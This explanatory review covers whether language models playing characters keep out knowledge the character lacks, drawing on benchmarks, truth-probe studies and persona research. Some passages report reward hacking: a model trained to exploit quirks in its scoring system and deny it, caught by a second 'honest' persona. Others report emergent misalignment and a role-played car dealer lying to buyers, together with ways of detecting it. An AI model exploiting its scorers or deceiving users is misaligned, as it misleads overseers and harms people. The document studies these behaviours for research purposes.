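| ReverieMem with shuffled tags | 31% | 77% |

An ordinary search over the whole book gives every character the same memory, and the played characters almost never declined to answer. Restricting characters to the facts visible to them raised the share of correct refusals from 50% to 81%. When the tags were shuffled, so that characters had the wrong facts, they still declined often but could no longer answer the questions they should, which shows that the content of the tags matters as well as the amount they hide.

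The filter still let through about one in five of the questions the character should have declined. When Tang and colleagues ran the model with no retrieved text, it correctly declined only 38% of the time. Some of its wrong answers were probably guesses among the four options, but others may have come from Conan Doyle's stories in the training data.

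## Whether a played character sets aside what the model learned in training

Software can't filter out what a model learned in training, so when a model plays Darwin in 1882, the model itself has to keep its knowledge of DNA out of every reply. It may fail openly, by having him mention genes, or less visibly, by letting its modern knowledge influence his opinions. Even if every line suits 1882, the model may still internally treat DNA as real and the aether as a mistake.

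### Characters who know their own future

In 2024, models playing characters often gave answers that revealed knowledge the characters should not have. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) interviewed models playing 14 characters from four series of novels at particular moments in their stories. For example, Harry Potter in his fifth year at school should not know that he will marry Ginny Weasley. The prompt told the model not to mention anything later than the chosen moment. The benchmark has 10,895 questions, and the main experiment used a sample of 600.

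| GPT-4o's consistent answers about | Later events | Past events the character missed | Past events the character attended |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction only | 46% | 74% | 90% |
| With hints about time and place | 94.5% | 84% | 83% |

No model scored above 51% on later events with any of the existing methods that Ahn and colleagues tried. Asking GPT-4 Turbo to think step by step raised its score from 46.5% to 48.5%, and letting it search the novels lowered it to 33.5%.

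To produce the hints, the same model first works out which book and chapter a question refers to. If that chapter comes after the character's point in the story, the model gets a note about this before it answers. GPT-4o could therefore work out the order of events well enough, but usually didn't apply it while speaking as the character. The hints also caused some wrong denials, which lowered accuracy on events the character had attended.

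Some questions encourage the error by treating a later event as past. One asks first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school, and a model may just play along with the premise, as a human actor might.

More recent models are better at denying knowledge that their character should lack. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026), researchers told personas running on two GPT-5.6 models that they had never heard of certain real items, then asked whether they knew them. In 96 questions per model, no persona claimed to. But when personas under the same instruction rated the items, their ratings of favourable ones still shifted upwards, by 0.29 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Terra on the study's measure. Both confidence intervals exclude zero. Ratings of unfavourable items showed no clear shift. A Darwin who behaved like this would say he had never heard of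 a well-regarded book, then rate it slightly too highly.

Zhang cites a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which models similarly recognise the limits of a role's knowledge and then answer beyond them.

Skills seem at least as hard to set aside as facts. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) tested five models instructed to answer as Norwegian fifth-graders who were still learning to read well. The models got between 96% and 97% right, with GPT-5.4 the highest, while real students got 69% and random guessing would get 38%.

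### A mixture of speakers

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, blame many failures of simulated people on the training that turns a model into an assistant. Before that training, a model has learned to continue text by a great many people. Its prediction of the next utterance $u$ in a context $c$ should approximate a mixture over the possible states $z$ of whoever is speaking, including their beliefs and goals:

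$$p^*(u \mid c) = \int p^*(u \mid c, z)\, p^*(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

If the context makes it nearly certain that the speaker is Darwin, the mixture narrows to what Darwin would say. On this account, the model should not mention DNA, even without an instruction to withhold it, because nobody in Darwin's position ever wrote about it.

Kang and colleagues' experiments give the account some support for style. On three collections of online text, lines written by pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97 for similarity to human lines, where 1 means indistinguishable, and the assistant versions of the same models scored much lower. For knowledge, the researchers concede that both kinds of model struggle to "unknow" things. Pretrained models reproduce typical human errors, but usually less often than people make them. Kang and colleagues offer this as a discussion point, not a measured result. If they are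 right, assistant training can't be the whole reason that simulated characters know too much.

They propose that a second model estimate how likely such a person would be to know a given fact, and allow the fact with that probability. This would work rather like Ahn and colleagues' hints, but it would still need a model that correctly judges what such a person knows.

### False statements that Darwin would accept

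The model's answers alone can't show what it treats as true while it plays a character. Sturgeon and colleagues used historical personas to study this because it is reasonably clear what such people believed. They note that nobody really knows what a fictional character like Voldemort is supposed to think is true.

They chose 15 personas. Ten are real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie, Herodotus and Richard Nixon, and five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they sorted statements by whether each is true today and whether the persona would accept it.

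| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The luminiferous aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison is between the two statements in the top row, which are both false. A probe that tracked only present-day truth should give them similar outputs whichever character the model is playing. If the model took on Darwin's view, the probe's output should shift toward "true" for the aether statement but not for the other one.

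Each persona has 120 statements of each kind, half about the persona's own field and half about general beliefs of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and Claude Opus 4.7 audited them, so the labels for what Darwin would have believed depend largely on language models' judgement.

The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B its personas in four ways, with a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, as a check:

- A *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, described the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
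- Up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt gave biographical facts in the first person, without naming the character.
- Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.
- *Open Character Training*, a method by Sharan Maiya and co-workers, started from a short written description of the character's voice and worldview. It trained the model to prefer answers that fit the description over its own out-of-character answers, then trained it further on reflections about itself as the character.

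When the researchers asked the model for details such as its name and birthplace, it answered as the character 100% of the time with the system prompt and 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning. With the biographical facts, it did so only about half the time. The rate was 80% to 100% for famous people and 0% for some obscure ones.

For comparison, the researchers included *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, also becomes harmful on unrelated subjects. The Llama version gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none. It plays no historical character, so they tested it on other false claims, such as denials of well-documented atrocities.

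### The probe, the challenge and the follow-up question

The truth probe learned from 800 true and 800 false factual statements. To score a statement about the aether, the researchers put it in the user's part of the conversation and read the residual stream at its last token. They then rescaled the raw score $s$ with the average scores of known true and false statements:

$$s' = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}.$$

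A typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. Fine-tuning can change the direction along which a model represents truth, so a new probe was trained for each fine-tuned model.

Two further tests measure behaviour. In the challenge test, the model's earlier turn contains the false claim, and the user replies that many experts disagree. Another model then judges whether the character stands by the claim. The reasoning test asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. If the claim is about the aether, the question might be whether light could cross completely empty space.

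| Llama 3.3 70B after | Rise in truth score | Claim defended | Claim used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model playing Darwin made in-character claims about the aether, but it didn't hold to them firmly when someone objected, and the probe's readings hardly changed. Open Character Training made the character about as resistant to objections as emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe's readings less.

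The three figures in the first column measure slightly different things, so the gaps between them mean little, though their order is probably right. The 0.05 is how much the persona's falsehoods rose. The 0.124 is how much more the persona's falsehoods rose than falsehoods the persona would reject, measured at layer 30 of the model's 80. The same measure gives 0.201 at layer 56. The 0.28 averages two categories of claim, denying atrocities and praising their perpetrators, while the 56% next to it covers all 13 categories, including harmless ones.

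Longer training doesn't explain the contrast either. The researchers trained a model to play the mathematician Ada Lovelace, using the same number of examples and the same settings as for the misaligned model. With 7,049 examples, the truth score rose by 0.17 for Lovelace's falsehoods and by 0.44 for the misaligned model's falsehoods. The Lovelace model defended 3% of its claims, and the misaligned model defended 46%.

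### Why Darwin gives way about the aether

In one exchange, a model fine-tuned to play Darwin says that the aether fills all of space. When the user says that experts disagree, the character answers that he is "no physicist" and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as the model giving up the false belief while staying in character.

But a real Darwin might have said the same. The persona's description calls him modest and says he will acknowledge uncertainty, so he could well defer to physicists even if he believed in the aether. Taken alone, the low rate of defence could therefore reflect the persona's modesty as easily as the model's beliefs.

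After persona fine-tuning, the characters defended 64.9% of the true statements they would have accepted, 14.2% of the false statements they would have accepted, and 0.5% of the false statements they would have rejected. A modest character should be as willing to give up natural selection as the aether, since the character believes in both. But the characters mostly defended their beliefs where modern science agrees with them. What the model learned in training therefore leaks into their answers, even though the conversation never mentions anything after 1882.

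The probe also weakly predicts which of the persona's falsehoods the model will defend. The model defends about 7% of statements that score one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those that score one standard deviation above. This relation held in 14 of the 15 personas.

The misaligned model's results are harder to interpret because it defended claims at high rates in every category, including simple facts about capitals and mountains, where the ordinary model almost always backed down. It still defended its harmful falsehoods more often than true statements (56% against 35%).

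### The protection gap

Each way of giving the model a persona lowered the probe's raw scores for statements of nearly every kind, including plainly true ones. Part of this is an effect of the chat format, so the absolute scores mean little. The persona's own falsehoods fell less than the matched ones it would reject, however, and Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference the *protection gap*:

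$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{accepted}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is the change in the average raw score of that group of falsehoods. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B the gap was 0.93 for persona fine-tuning, 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.56 for Open Character Training and 0.46 for the biographical facts. It was positive for all 15 personas under the system prompt and persona fine-tuning.

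The positive gap opened because the other falsehoods dropped, not because the model came to believe in the aether. After persona fine-tuning, the persona's falsehoods scored 0.43 on the scale from false to true, while truths that the persona would accept scored 0.86. The persona's falsehoods had risen by only 0.05, so they started near 0.38, presumably because old scientific theories sound plausible. A model fine-tuned to play Darwin treats the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth as even more false than before, and the claim about the aether as about as false as before.

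The gap also depends on how one measures it. With a new probe for each model and the scale from 0 to 1, the gap at layer 56 is 0.20 for Open Character Training and −0.03 for persona fine-tuning, which reverses their order on the raw gap. The large raw gap after persona fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of a deep change.

The gap is also only partly due to the character. In Llama, 32 facts about the right person produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30. The same number of facts drawn at random from the other personas' biographies produced a gap of 0.67, and encyclopaedia facts about places such as Antarctica produced one of about 0.33. The gap was positive for all 15 personas, even though the model never took on some of the obscure ones. Reading about people from the past seems to shift Llama towards older views in general, with a smaller additional shift for the particular person. In Qwen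 3 8B, only the right biography produced a gap.

These control results need some caution. On ordinary statements inside a chat, the probe, which was trained on plain text, ranked true statements above false ones well at Llama's layer 56 but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. For the same reason, 0.201 is a safer figure than 0.124 for Open Character Training.

### Truths that Darwin would reject

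If the model took up Darwin's view, its truth scores should also fall for true claims he would have rejected, such as continental drift. After prompting, biographical facts or persona fine-tuning, these scores fell no more than those for truths he would have accepted, or the extra drop was too small to distinguish from chance. So the model shields some of Darwin's errors but keeps what it knows about continental drift.

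Open Character Training had a stronger effect on Llama. Probe scores for truths that the persona's era rejected fell by 0.146 relative to scores for truths it accepted, and the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original. The probe evidence is shaky, because the fall appears with a newly trained probe but not with the original one. The truth direction rotated a lot during training, so the two probes no longer measure quite the same thing.

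The rise in the persona's falsehoods is better established. The new probe might simply have learned to recognise old-fashioned topics, so the researchers removed from the activations the direction that separates accepted from rejected falsehoods, and 61% of the effect remained.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that prompting and light fine-tuning select a character the model already contains, while heavier training can alter the model's own view of the world. The results fit this, although they come from two open-weight models well behind the frontier. Open Character Training on the larger model is the only case where a role seems to have changed both what the model says is true and, to some extent, what it represents as true.

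### Alice answers correctly and Bob does not

In the earlier *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied the same question with much simpler characters. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". In one dataset, the first digit of Bob's sums is always off by one, so he accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. In another, the prompt asks whether Bob thinks a city is the capital of its region, and he takes the largest city to be the capital. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models.

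The researchers trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer and the truth are the same. Such a probe might have learned to detect either whether an answer is correct or whether the model is about to say yes. On Bob's prompts, where the model gave Bob's wrong answer, probes in the middle layers still predicted the correct one. In later layers, the probes sometimes matched the model's output instead.

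They measured success by the share of a gap that a probe recovers,

$$\frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Here $A$ is the probability that the probe scores a random true item above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's own wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. On questions harder than any in the probe's training data, it recovered 75%, with a floor of 0.53, a ceiling of 0.87 and a score of 0.79.

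The model retains the correct answer through its final layer while it speaks as Bob, even where the probes do worse at finding it. A probe that Mallen and colleagues trained directly on correct answers in Bob's prompts did almost as well at that layer as the same kind of probe did in Alice's (0.862 against 0.867).

This agrees with the result for Darwin, but Bob is an easy case because his errors follow one rule, and the model learned them in the same fine-tuning that taught it Alice's right answers. Working out the truth once and then applying Bob's rule probably takes the least computation. Darwin's errors come from a whole picture of the world, which the model learned from text by people who believed it.

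### Whether the probe reads truth

A probe can give all these results and still read something other than what the model takes to be true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to unsupervised methods in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. One such method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, as truth requires. They prove that arbitrary features can also meet this requirement. "Darwin would accept this" is one, since he would accept that light needs an aether and reject the claim that it doesn't. In their experiments, the methods found whichever feature was most prominent. They expect future unsupervised methods to still have trouble telling a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

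The probes on Darwin were trained on labelled facts, which rules out features unrelated to truth. But they could still have learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training set, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text or whether a well-informed modern person would agree with it.

In a conversation with Darwin, the statement that the aether carries light becomes more likely than usual, and the statement that continents drift becomes much less likely. A probe that read likelihood in context should therefore score the first statement higher and the second lower. After persona fine-tuning, the first score barely rose and the second did not fall noticeably, so likelihood can't be most of what the probe reads. It might still explain the protection gap, because a probe that was slightly sensitive to what fits the conversation would score the aether claim above the claim that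 the Sun orbits the Earth, even if the model believed neither.

The other candidate, a character's opinion, fits the results on Bob's prompts poorly. A probe that had learned "the current speaker would agree" from Alice's prompts would have followed Bob's opinion on his prompts, and in the middle layers the probes did not. Even the two unsupervised methods that Mallen and colleagues tried rarely followed him. But when they trained contrast-consistent search on Bob's prompts as well, as its inventors intended, the share of the gap it recovered on his hard questions fell from 54% to 15%. Farquhar and colleagues' worry applies most directly to this case.

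For Darwin, Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to distinguish falsehoods the persona would accept from those it would reject. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's, so the truth probe is not measuring the persona's opinion. This also suggests that the model represents what people of an era believed alongside what is true, much as it represents the frame alongside the value slot in the stories about cups. But the separate probe may only have learned to distinguish theories that were once respectable from falsehoods that Claude made up, which a model could do without representing Darwin's view.

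Another doubt is that the statements appear in the user's turn, so the probe measures how the model processes a claim that someone puts to Darwin, rather than one it makes in his voice. Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results hardly change when they put the statements in the model's own turn.

### What a second persona can report

If the model's knowledge stays in place under a role, another persona running on the same weights might be able to state what the first one hides. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B used to test auditors. Anthropic had trained it to exploit invented quirks in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so.

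Dietz and colleagues trained a second, "honest" persona into an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. The main persona answers with the adapter off. The researchers then switch it on and add a short instruction, and the honest persona writes a review that ends in pass or fail.

| Who reviews the answer | Answers with a quirk caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
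| The trained model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| The honest persona, with the adapter off until the review begins | 78.0% | 91.5% |

The honest persona's overall accuracy was 96%. The ordinary Llama was given the same answers but was never trained on the quirks, so its 46% shows how much can be guessed from the text. The honest persona's reviews often named the particular quirk, which a model without that training could not identify. In many cases it also listed its quirks in an empty conversation. The adapter's training data contained none of them, so the information must come from the weights that both personas share, and training one persona to deny the quirks had not removed it.

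It is less clear that the honest persona reads what the first persona was thinking. In the best version, the adapter is on while the model processes the whole conversation again, so the honest persona works from recomputed activations. The version in the last row of the table used the first persona's original activations and did worse. A variant that learned from the trained model's own answers still caught 96.6% of the quirks in this setting, but it passed only 78% of clean answers.

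Dietz and colleagues tried to measure this separately with a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B. They swapped the system prompts of biased and unbiased answers, so that the prompt no longer matched the reasoning behind the answer. This lowered the accuracy of a persona trained and tested on Gemma's own answers by 9.2 percentage points. A persona trained and tested on answers by another model, Qwen3 14B, lost 4.5 points, and it had no earlier reasoning of its own to draw on. They attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of what the model had been doing. This is a small difference between two drops in accuracy, and they call the experiment approximate.

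The honest persona was also very poor at noticing statistics that the main persona had made up, unless its training included examples of exactly that. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the model may invent a figure without ever representing it as false, so a second persona would have nothing to report.

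## What access a simulated character has to the model's knowledge

The honest persona reported quirks that the main persona denied, so a model can retain information that the character it is playing denies. It is less clear whether that character has access to the information, partly because "access" can mean several things.

### Four senses of access

Mira Sen did not hear Alex say that the glove is in the church, but the model that plays her has read the remark. She could have access to it in any of four senses:

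- The glove's location is *decodable* if a probe can read it from the model's activations while the model produces Mira's lines.
- It is *available* to her if some change to the conversation, such as a new question or a different layout of the scene, would bring it into what she says or does. The model must still be playing Mira, and she must still not have heard the remark.
- It is *influential* if it already affects what she says or does in the conversation as it stands.
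- She *claims* it if she says that she knows where the glove is.

If Mira says she heard nothing and then walks straight to the church, the location influences her choice even though she doesn't claim to know it. If the same model reads the scene in a layout it handles well, and Mira searches with no preference for the church, the location no longer influences her. It is still available, because changing the layout would make it influence her again. Roughly this happened with Gemma-4-31B. If a probe could read the location but no question or layout ever brought it into her words or actions, it would only be decodable.

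A character can also claim to know something that the model does not represent at all. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a game of twenty questions in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers. So it never settled on an object, although it played someone who had. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a model avoids this if it writes the object down in hidden notes.

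Darwin shows the opposite mismatch. After light fine-tuning, modern knowledge seems to influence which of his beliefs he defends when a user objects, though he never claims to have it. Sturgeon and colleagues describe layers of believing what one says, from saying a sentence to defending it, reasoning from it, and finally representing it as true. The senses of access don't form a scale like that, because a character can claim a fact without being influenced by it, or the reverse.

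Twin scenes make the difference between "available" and "influential" precise. Let $c_F$ be the prompt in which Alex mentions the glove in the church, $c_G$ the twin in which he mentions the broom in the stairwell, and $u$ whatever Mira says or does next. The hidden remark is influential if, by more than a trivial amount,

$$p(u \mid c_F) \neq p(u \mid c_G).$$

It is available if there is at least one permitted change $t$ to the conversation for which

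$$p(u \mid t(c_F)) \neq p(u \mid t(c_G)).$$

Net use estimates the difference in the upper formula, but only for replies that name the object or the place. Facts the model learned in training have no twin scene, because nobody can produce a copy of a model that differs only in never having learned about DNA. For these facts, researchers have to use rougher comparisons, such as between falsehoods Darwin would accept and ones he would reject.

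### From a shared record to access

One could argue that a character has access to everything the model knows about a scene:

1. The model keeps a single record of the facts, whichever character it is playing.
2. The record still contains the hidden fact while the model produces the character's lines.
3. The model computes those lines from the record.
4. The hidden fact can therefore affect the lines.
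5. So the character has access to the hidden fact.

There is fairly good evidence for a single record, since beliefs and reality share a value slot, but it comes from asking models questions about characters, and nobody has located the slot while a model speaks as one. There is better evidence that hidden facts persist. Models that played a narrator reported the hidden speech almost every time, and probes could still find the right answer while a model gave Bob's wrong one. If there is a single record, it follows from how transformers work that the model computes the characters' lines from it. The same weights produce every character's words, and nothing in the design stops attention from reaching an earlier sentence when a different character is speaking.

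The last step of the argument is weak. "Can affect" means only that a fact is available, but the conclusion is usually taken to mean that the fact influences the character. A model can have a fact available and not select it when answering for the character. When Steele and colleagues asked models what Anna believes about the cup, the models gave its true colour at most 3% of the time. The models held that colour in the same kind of slot as the colour Anna believes it to be, and they reported it readily when asked about reality.

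The same thing can happen with facts from training. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) discusses an experiment by Stephanie Lin and co-workers that used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. Models answered about 38% of them truthfully after a generic prompt. That rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully, and fell below 20% after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the models must have been able to produce many right answers that the default speaker didn't give. These models are several generations old and the percentages would be different today, but one model that behaves this way is enough to show that it can happen.

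An attention head computes its weights with an exponential function, so no weight is ever exactly zero, and any barrier between a character and a fact has to be learned and is probably imperfect. A defender of the argument could therefore make the weaker claim that the fact is still available to the character. This is reasonable as a claim about transformers in general, but it does not show that a particular model's barrier fails under any realistic question. Four of the six proprietary models that Zhang tested hardly leaked the hidden remark even after he changed the format, so for those models the remark was close to unavailable within the range of changes he tried.

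### From selection to ignorance

The opposite argument is that a character's lines draw only on what the model selects for that character. The model does not select the hidden fact, so the fact doesn't affect anything the character says or does. On this view, the character is ignorant in every way that matters even though the model has the fact, just as Watson can be ignorant of a solution that Conan Doyle knows.

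*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a thought experiment in which a simulated character seems to lack knowledge that the model has. A model has learned to simulate two people, one with knowledge up to 2025 and one with knowledge up to 2020. Its developer then trains it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to make the better-informed person lie, or it could switch to the other person whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case nobody lies, because the person who answers "genuinely doesn't know".

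Even there, the model has to recognise that a question is about the 2024 Olympics before it can switch. Information about the topic influences which character speaks, though it may not influence what that character says. Recognising the topic doesn't require knowing who won, so the ignorance about the results can still be complete. (Marks and colleagues call a mechanism that picks the persona a "router". It is unrelated to the routers that select between belief and reality at a question.)

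The open-weight models that leak the fact into Mira's lines contradict the premise that the model does not select it. Most of them could correctly state, out of character, what Mira could hear, so a model's correct description of what a character doesn't know is weak evidence that it will keep the fact out of the character's lines.

The models that rarely leak fit the argument much better, but Zhang tested them only on what the character reports, and the argument requires that the fact have no effect on anything the character does. His experiment on where characters search used four of the open models instead. There is also some evidence that choices don't always follow reports. Personas running on GPT-5.6 Sol denied having heard of certain real items but still rated the well-regarded ones slightly too highly.

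Mira's silence can also come about in two ways. The model might never retrieve the remark while it speaks as her, which makes her resemble someone who didn't hear it. Or it might retrieve the remark and suppress it, which makes her resemble someone keeping a secret, who could give it away by avoiding the church too carefully. A researcher who can see the model's probabilities could compare them for every possible next word in the twin scenes, instead of counting the replies that name the church. If the probabilities barely differed at any point in Mira's reply, her ignorance would be as complete as that conversation could show.

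Mira's ignorance would still differ from a person's in one respect. Someone who didn't hear Alex can't report his words, however a companion phrases the question, but Mira's ignorance may end when the game's developers rearrange the scene data. She really is ignorant in conversations where selection works, but that doesn't ensure she will be in the next one.

### Who holds the knowledge

What we take a character to be determines whether it makes sense to say that the model knows something the character doesn't. On Andreas's account, a language model predicting a text infers partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the text's author and of other people the text mentions, and these representations then influence what the model writes.

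Andreas illustrates this with an encyclopedia written by a committee that disagrees. Some authors believe a set of propositions $\mathcal{A}$, others believe a different set $\mathcal{B}$, and the rest believe everything in both, even where the two sets contradict each other. He trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote which. At the fifth of ten steps through an article, a linear probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy. When he started the network from the average state for authors who believe $\mathcal{A}$, such an author could have written 89% of its articles. The other 11% mixed both sets, so even in this very simple case, some articles included statements that the simulated author would reject.

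Andreas concludes that there is no reason to expect a model trained on the encyclopedia's conflicting authors to have beliefs as a whole, and that beliefs "exist only for individual agents being modeled in context". On this view, knowledge belongs to the simulated author, and the network has the information needed to simulate each one. A leak would then be a mistake about who is speaking. When Mira repeats Alex's remark, for example, the model is writing her as someone who heard it.

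One of his examples from GPT-3 has two such agents in a single passage. Pat, who has never seen a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum, predicts that the ball will land first. The narrator then says that this is incorrect and explains why. The model had the correct physics available throughout but used it only in the narrator's explanation.

Shanahan and colleagues attribute even less to the model. They distinguish a *simulator*, the model together with the procedure that samples text from it, from the characters it produces, which they call *simulacra*. In their account, the simulator has no beliefs, not even simulated ones, but a character can appear to have beliefs to the extent that the role-play is convincing. Their example is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which names France as the champions. They compare this to a person asserting a falsehood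 in good faith, but explain it as role-play of a helpful, knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

They also write that the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of its characters' capacities. The simulator can therefore produce any fact that some character could produce, but a given character may not be able to produce every fact the simulator can. The argument from a shared record overlooks this difference. On their account, a leak is a poor portrayal of Mira, since there is nobody behind her who knows about the glove. However, their paper covers only models without further training, and they expect that fine-tuning may blur the line between simulator and character. The recent studies of leaks mostly used fine-tuned models.

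Marks and colleagues at Anthropic apply a similar idea to trained assistants. According to their *persona selection model*, a model first learns to simulate many characters, and further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. They think it makes sense to attribute beliefs to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a story, but risky to attribute them to the language model, which they compare to an author or actor.

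This comparison helps distinguish a character's ignorance from the model's own. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. The truth probes suggest that Darwin's aether is mostly the first case, in which the model knows better. When an assistant miscounts the letters in "strawberry", Marks and colleagues think the model itself probably doesn't know the answer.

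They leave open how far the model resembles an author, and the possibilities differ in who would hold a hidden fact:

| Picture of the model | Who holds what the Assistant does not know |
|---|---|
| An alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask | The alien agent, which could use the fact for its own ends |
| A human-like actor who plays the Assistant | The actor, who may or may not keep it out of the performance |
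| A neutral engine that simulates the Assistant | Nobody, although the engine contains the information |

Leaks can't settle which picture is right, because a careless actor and a faulty engine would both produce them. Marks and colleagues are unsure too, but one of their experiments suggests that the separation between speakers is imperfect after training. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who is tossing a coin to decide between asking for a harmless probability puzzle and asking for help poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the user's text, it wrote the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over many variants, the version without further training had no clear preference. The Assistant's preferences thus affected text the model wrote for the user. The experiment tested preferences, not knowledge, but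 facts could plausibly cross between speakers in the same way.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to quasi-agents with *quasi-beliefs*, a term that leaves open whether these are real beliefs. He identifies the quasi-agent with a thread, a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. That decision matters little here, because the choice of term doesn't affect whether the hidden remark changes what Mira does.

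More importantly, Chalmers attributes beliefs to an entity tied to a single conversation. If everything in the conversation belongs to that entity, so does the remark that Mira didn't hear. Two characters in one conversation would then share a single holder of beliefs, while two instances of the model with separate prompts would be separate holders. This would separate what is known from what is unknown by conversation rather than by character, as filtering the prompt also does. But this extends Chalmers's view beyond its purpose. He asks what a user is talking to, which is usually a single character, and a story with a large cast raises a different question.

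Sturgeon and colleagues take from Chalmers a distinction between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realised it. They try to measure this difference using statements about Darwin's era. A model that had fully realised Darwin would represent the aether as real, so it would have no conflicting truth to keep out of his lines. Only Open Character Training on the larger model came anywhere near this.

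### Characters described as ignorant

Stating in the prompt that Mira did not hear the remark mainly affects what she claims. The remark may still influence her, depending on the model and the prompt's layout, so a developer can't rely on that statement alone to make her act as if she hadn't heard it.

The description can also produce the wrong kind of character. Marks and colleagues discuss how to train an assistant that must not reveal its system prompt, which could say either that it doesn't know what the prompt contains or that it can't say. They predict that training it to claim ignorance would make it more willing to lie in general, because a person who gave that answer would be a liar. They have not reported a test of this prediction. The same reasoning suggests that an instruction to have Mira deny all knowledge of the glove may lead the model to play someone who knows and hides it,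 when the developer wanted someone who never knew. Both versions of Mira give the same answer to a direct question but may look for the glove in different places, so a test of ignorance that includes only questions would miss the difference.

### What a deceiving character needs

A character who deceives someone has to keep track of both the truth and what the other person falsely believes. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a malicious user who prompts a model to play a dealer who sells cars for more than they are worth. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage, because lying to both buyers about both facts would be caught immediately. Once A believes that the car is three years old, the dealer also has to remember that and keep later remarks consistent with it.

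The mechanisms that track beliefs could also let a simulated dealer lie to a buyer about an item's age. Value slots could hold both the real age and the age the buyer believes, a lookback could find what the buyer has been told, and routers could select between the two ages. But researchers found these mechanisms while models completed sentences about one frame at a time, whereas a lying dealer has to compare two frames to choose a single sentence. Steele and colleagues state that their stories don't test whether a model can predict actions from beliefs. Nobody has shown that a model uses the same slots and routers when its character lies. It might instead imitate sales talk from its training data, without representing what the buyer believes.

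An experiment on an open-weight model could distinguish these possibilities. A researcher would have the model play the dealer with each buyer, then delete the belief router's directions at the tokens where the dealer begins to speak. If the dealer started lying to A about the mileage, which A already knows, that would be evidence that the dealer's lies depend on the router. Deleting the same number of random directions would serve as a control, in case any deletion disrupts the dealer's sales talk.

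Deception can also show in a character's behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues expect that if a user regenerates an answer many times, made-up answers will vary widely, while a deceiving character will give much the same false answer each time. A sincerely mistaken character would also repeat its false answer, so they suggest that one person talk to the dealer in two separate conversations, posing as buyers who know different things. A deceiver's story would change with what the buyer knows.

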